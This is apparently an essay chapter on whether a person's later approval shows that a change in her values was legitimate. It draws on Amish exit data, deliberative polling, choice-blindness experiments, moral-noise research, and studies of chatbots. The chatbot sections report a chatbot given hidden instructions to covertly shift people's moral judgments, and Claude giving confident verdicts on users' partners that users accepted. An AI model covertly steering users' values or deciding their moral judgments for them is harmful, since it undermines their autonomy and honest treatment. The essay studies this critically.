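Mazie asks whether rumspringa gives young people a meaningful chance to leave, and thinks political philosophers who would tolerate such communities greatly underestimate what a meaningful right to leave requires, while those who would reform them don't see how far outsiders would have to intervene to provide one. Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, suggests adding "entrance paths" into the wider society, designed for adults rather than children. The room Leah's aunt keeps for her in the city is one such path.

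Even so, the Amish figures count against the idea that only ignorance keeps people like Anna at home. Greksa and Korbin used a 1993 church directory to find out what had become of the grown children of one large settlement in Ohio:

| Born | Men who left the Amish | Women who left the Amish |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–1937 | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| 1938–1947 | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| 1948–1957 | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| 1958–1967 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

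Young people left the settlement less often over this period, even though they were seeing more of the outside world. Between 1973 and 1993 the share of household heads who farmed fell from 31 to 17 per cent, and more men went to work in factories, often beside people who weren't Amish.

This doesn't prove that seeing the world made them want to stay. The church had once excommunicated men for taking factory jobs, and when it stopped, a young man without land could earn a living and remain Amish. In the Lancaster settlement in Pennsylvania, the same move away from farming coincided with more people leaving. The Ohio figures are also rough. Greksa and Korbin had no definite information about 29 per cent of the people they counted as having left, and some of the youngest group, still between 25 and 35, may have left later.

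Anderson found only 154 outsiders who had joined the Amish in the past 70 or 80 years, and Amish America's *Study*, an account of the same research, adds that many of them later left. Ruth, who gave up accountancy for the farm, would be very unusual among the Amish. We can't calculate what share of outsiders would join if they tried the life, because hardly any try it and the Amish don't look for converts. But if people mostly come to prefer the kind of life they grew up with, we would expect most Amish teenagers to go home after rumspringa and most outsiders never to consider joining. The 85 per cent may therefore reflect upbringing more than the merits of Amish life.

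### A weekend of argument

In a *deliberative poll*, the organizers control much more carefully what people hear. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method, in which a random sample of citizens answer a survey, study the issues, discuss them and answer the survey again. The organizers prepare briefing papers with arguments for and against each proposal. Trained moderators run the small-group discussions, and the participants question experts who disagree with each other. In Anna's case, the visitor and an elder would take turns talking to her, and somebody else would check that neither left out inconvenient facts.

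*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, an event that brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The participants and a control group that did not attend answered the same questions.

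Some opinions changed a lot. Before the weekend, 79 per cent of the Republicans wanted to make undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live and work legally in the United States, but afterwards only 40 per cent did. Among the Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from around 60 per cent to around 20. The two parties ended up closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, and came to dislike each other less.

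Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, went back to both groups about a year later. The people who had attended voted differently from the control group, which the researchers attribute to a greater interest in politics that began with the weekend. The event therefore had lasting effects, but this doesn't show that each new opinion lasted, since someone could follow the news more closely for a year and still drift back to her old view of savings bonds.

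The control group makes it fairly certain that the weekend caused the immediate changes, but it doesn't show which part of the weekend did. The participants read the briefing papers, but they also ate and talked with people they would normally have avoided. A Republican who liked an immigrant in his group might have changed his mind without learning any new facts.

We also can't tell how many of these people changed their ends and not just their views about means. A Democrat who stopped supporting the savings bond may have cared about poor children as much as ever but decided that the money would do more good elsewhere, like the man who learns that his gin is petrol. Anna's choice between the farm and the city is more a matter of ends, so a weekend of policy discussion is weak evidence about how such a preference would respond to new information.

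### Defending choices they never made

People in the deliberative poll knew that others were trying to inform them, but the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall have spent two decades studying people who don't know that anyone has interfered. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), they and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but in a few trials he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

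Participants noticed the switch at the time in only about 13 per cent of these trials. Including people who said later that they had suspected something raised the figure to about a quarter. The rest explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wore none. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. When asked about an imaginary experiment with such a switch, 84 per cent of the people who had noticed nothing said that they would spot it.

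People have little at stake when they judge a stranger's face, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the trick on moral opinions. They gave 160 people a questionnaire on a clipboard that secretly replaced two of the statements with their opposites, so that someone who had agreed with a principle now appeared to have agreed with its reverse. When the participants read their answers aloud and discussed them, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the two reversals. About half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally said.

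Some participants may have noticed the swap and been too polite to object, but politeness doesn't explain as well why their later preferences also changed. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose a second time between the same pairs of faces. People tended to pick the face they had first rejected if the experimenter had earlier falsely presented it as their choice.

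Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found the same with politics. They altered some of the answers 140 people had given on current political issues, and the participants corrected only about half of the alterations. A week later, their attitudes were still closer to the false answers than they had been at the start. The shift was considerably larger among people who had also been asked to argue for the false answer. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. People who did better on a test of analytical thinking corrected more of the alterations, but people more involved in politics did not.

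These were changes of degree, and no participant became a different person in the way Beth did in Mele's story. But the experiments make Beth's case less fanciful, because the process worked through the participants' own reasoning. Suppose the visitor told Anna she had said last week that she would love to see the city, when she had said only that she wouldn't mind, and then asked what attracted her to it. She might well think of three good reasons. If she remembered them the following week, they would be her own reasons, and she could defend them sincerely.

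### Five minutes with a chatbot

Someone can influence people's views without falsifying their answers. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Each read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who is poor at her job, and rated how immoral each was on a scale from 1 to 9. They then spent five minutes with a chatbot before rating the same behaviour again.

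For four of the eight cases, the chatbot had secret instructions to shift the participant's judgement without ever revealing the direction. If she had rated the behaviour above 5, it was to make her more lenient, for instance by asking about the manager's motives and the pressure on him. If she had rated it below 5, it was to make her stricter by bringing up the harm to others or the duties of the manager's job. If she had rated it exactly 5, the direction was random. For the other four cases, another chatbot made small talk about subjects like cats and dogs. Fourteen to sixteen days later, 47 of the participants rated everything again.

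| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| None (small talk) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Psychologists often measure such changes with Cohen's *d*, which compares a change with the spread of the scores, and they conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. Teng and colleagues report 1.58 for the immediate move towards strictness, and between 0.83 and 1.05 for the moves towards leniency. On the rating scale, the shift towards leniency was only half a point immediately after the conversation and two thirds of a point after two weeks. The differences between the second and third ratings were too small to rule out chance, although Teng and colleagues suggest that the effects grew stronger over time.

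The two-week result is less secure than the immediate one. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way on their own, because a person who gives an unusually high score once will often give a lower one next time. Among the cases that got only small talk, those with first ratings above 5 had also fallen by the follow-up. Those ratings hadn't fallen after five minutes, so the moral discussion probably caused the immediate change in the other cases. But small talk is a poor comparison for a moral discussion, because some participants might have moved towards the middle if they had just thought about the manager for five more minutes.

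Participants rated the two chatbots about equally likable and equally convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence, but these ratings are indirect evidence, because someone can notice that a salesman is steering her and still find him pleasant. Still, it is striking that people found the chatbot that changed their judgments no more convincing than the one that talked about pets.

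It is harder to say whether the chatbot manipulated them. It hid its aim and chose a side based only on the participant's first rating, so it would have argued the opposite way if she had started at the other end of the scale. On Klenk's view, that counts heavily against it. Yet a manager's motives and the harm to his staff are relevant to how badly he behaved. A participant who rated him 8 because she had never thought about the pressure on him might be right to change her answer to 7, even though the chatbot's choice of side didn't depend on which rating was right.

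The chatbot also had little lasting effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers. Punishment ratings shifted slightly overall straight after the conversation, but that shift had disappeared two weeks later. By then, however, ratings had risen in the cases where the chatbot had argued for strictness. Someone who calls the manager's behaviour less immoral but wants him punished just as severely may not have changed her values very much.

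### Asking Claude who is right

An experiment with hidden instructions doesn't show how often ordinary chatbot conversations affect people's values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Other Claude models classified the conversations so that no researcher had to read them.

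Sharma and colleagues call a value judgment *inauthentic* if it doesn't fit the person's own values, meaning deep principles that guide her across many situations rather than passing preferences. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. She knows that the forest matters ecologically, but a conversation with an AI system pressures her, without her realizing it, to adopt the view that economic needs come first. Her facts are all right, but the conversation has distorted her sense of what matters. The same would be true if she valued jobs above forests and the conversation pushed her the other way.

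Nobody can determine a person's deep values from a chat, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for distortion by looking for users who let Claude make their moral judgments. In a moderate case, a user might ask whether she is a good person, and in a severe one she might say that she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations, which would be 150 to 1,500 in the whole sample. Typically, users asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong, Claude gave a confident verdict such as "toxic" or "manipulative", and they accepted it, rarely pushing back.

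The study found no conversation in its sample in which a user had clearly adopted an inauthentic value judgment. This is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because the method relied on signs such as the user returning to the same chat and expressing regret. The study found signs of people acting against their values in 0.018 per cent of conversations. Some had sent a lover or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

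Sharma and colleagues recognize that handing over a judgment isn't always a loss. Children sensibly defer to their parents, and some adults choose to live under an authority. If Anna regularly asks the elders whether she is a good daughter and accepts their answers, an observer could call that a moderate case of potential distortion. Whether deferring to them actually distorts her judgment depends on what she values, and a record of the conversations wouldn't settle the question.

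Sharma and colleagues examined what users thought of these exchanges in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. This held for all three kinds of distortion they measured: of beliefs, value judgments and actions.

Ratings were mixed in conversations with signs that a distortion had actually happened. People whose beliefs had become distorted, some of whom now thought that the police or their relatives were secretly watching them, still rated the conversations above average. Ratings were well below average when people had acted against their values or made inauthentic value judgments. But the classifier often identified those cases by the user's regret, so low ratings are to be expected. It would mostly have missed people who had changed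 in the same way and were pleased about it.

Companies use ratings like these to train their systems, so training could reward a chatbot for telling people what to think of their partners. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's scoring models on 360 invented conversations designed to get a chatbot to make someone's judgments for them. The frequency of this behaviour did not change much when they chose the answers that the model scored highest.

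### Real change and noise

All this research compares what people say at different times, and people's answers vary even when nobody is trying to influence them. Suppose Anna always prefers the farm, but tiredness or a bad mood makes her give the wrong answer one time in ten. If the visitor asks her before and after the tour, there is an 18 per cent chance that her answers will differ even though her preference hasn't changed.

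In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how large this problem is for moral choices. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them, how long they had waited, how much they used to drink and how many years of life the transplant would give them. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of these came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

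On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. They were more consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient than when the considerations conflicted. They were slightly less consistent when they took longer to decide. Hard choices take longer, so this doesn't mean that thinking unsettles people, but it also doesn't support the hope that more thought on a hard question will always produce a firmer answer.

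Keswani and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact about the patients in each session, to see whether people changed how they decided. About half of the participants came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. We should trust their early answers if they were getting tired and taking shortcuts, but their late ones if they were working out what mattered to them. Another large group, of 153 people, gave unstable answers and kept changing the weights. They may have been careless, or judging each patient's case on its merits.

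This instability matters for anyone who wants to build an AI system that follows people's moral views. Systems trained on a person's own choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one, and their predictions for the least stable group mostly got worse over time. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell a legitimate change of mind from noise by looking at choices alone, and should also ask people for their reasons.

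Asking people for their reasons would help in some cases. If Anna said she had picked the city because she misread the question, the visitor could ignore her answer. But the choice-blindness experiments make this remedy look less promising. People gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made, and in the political experiments, giving reasons made the planted opinion more likely to last. A researcher who asks people to explain random answers may turn some of them into real preferences.

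### How much later approval shows

Anna's approval of a change in her values is evidence of its legitimacy only if people are more likely to approve of legitimate changes than illegitimate ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of people approve after honest persuasion and 80 per cent after skilful manipulation. If we initially thought the two equally likely in Anna's case, her approval should raise our confidence that the visitor was honest from 50 to only about 53 per cent. Her regret would be stronger evidence, because it would lower our confidence to about 33 per cent.

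None of this research measured those two percentages, but several results suggest that they are close. People accepted reversed moral statements as their own and argued for them. Users with newly distorted beliefs gave their conversations above-average ratings. People liked the chatbot with the hidden aim as much as the one without it. Most people who had missed the switched photographs were also sure that they would notice such a switch, so Anna's assurance that she would know if somebody had been manipulating her wouldn't add much evidence.

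Approval can also be weak evidence when the alternative is painful. According to Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth*, only a few Amish people leave the church after baptism. This may be because most are glad they joined, but a person who leaves after baptism can lose her whole family, so many people would stay, and perhaps talk themselves into being glad of it, even if they had joined for bad reasons.

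Regret is stronger evidence of improper influence, but it isn't proof either, because people can also regret a choice they made freely if it turns out badly. The Claude users who said a message "wasn't me" had usually just seen it go wrong, and some of them might have happily called it their own if it had won their lovers back.

Anna's approval would count for more if she gave it after learning how the change had come about. The people in the choice-blindness experiments who defended the wrong answer didn't know about the trick. If they had been shown their original answers and still preferred the new ones, we would have more reason to think the new opinions were their own. Similarly, if the visitor explained how he had ordered his facts and let Anna hear the rest, and she still wanted to go, we would have more reason to think the wish was hers.

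Even this wouldn't make the way he first persuaded her legitimate. To find out whether he changed her mind fairly, we would have to look at what he told her, what he left out and how free she was to walk away, and we can learn very little about these from her gratitude.
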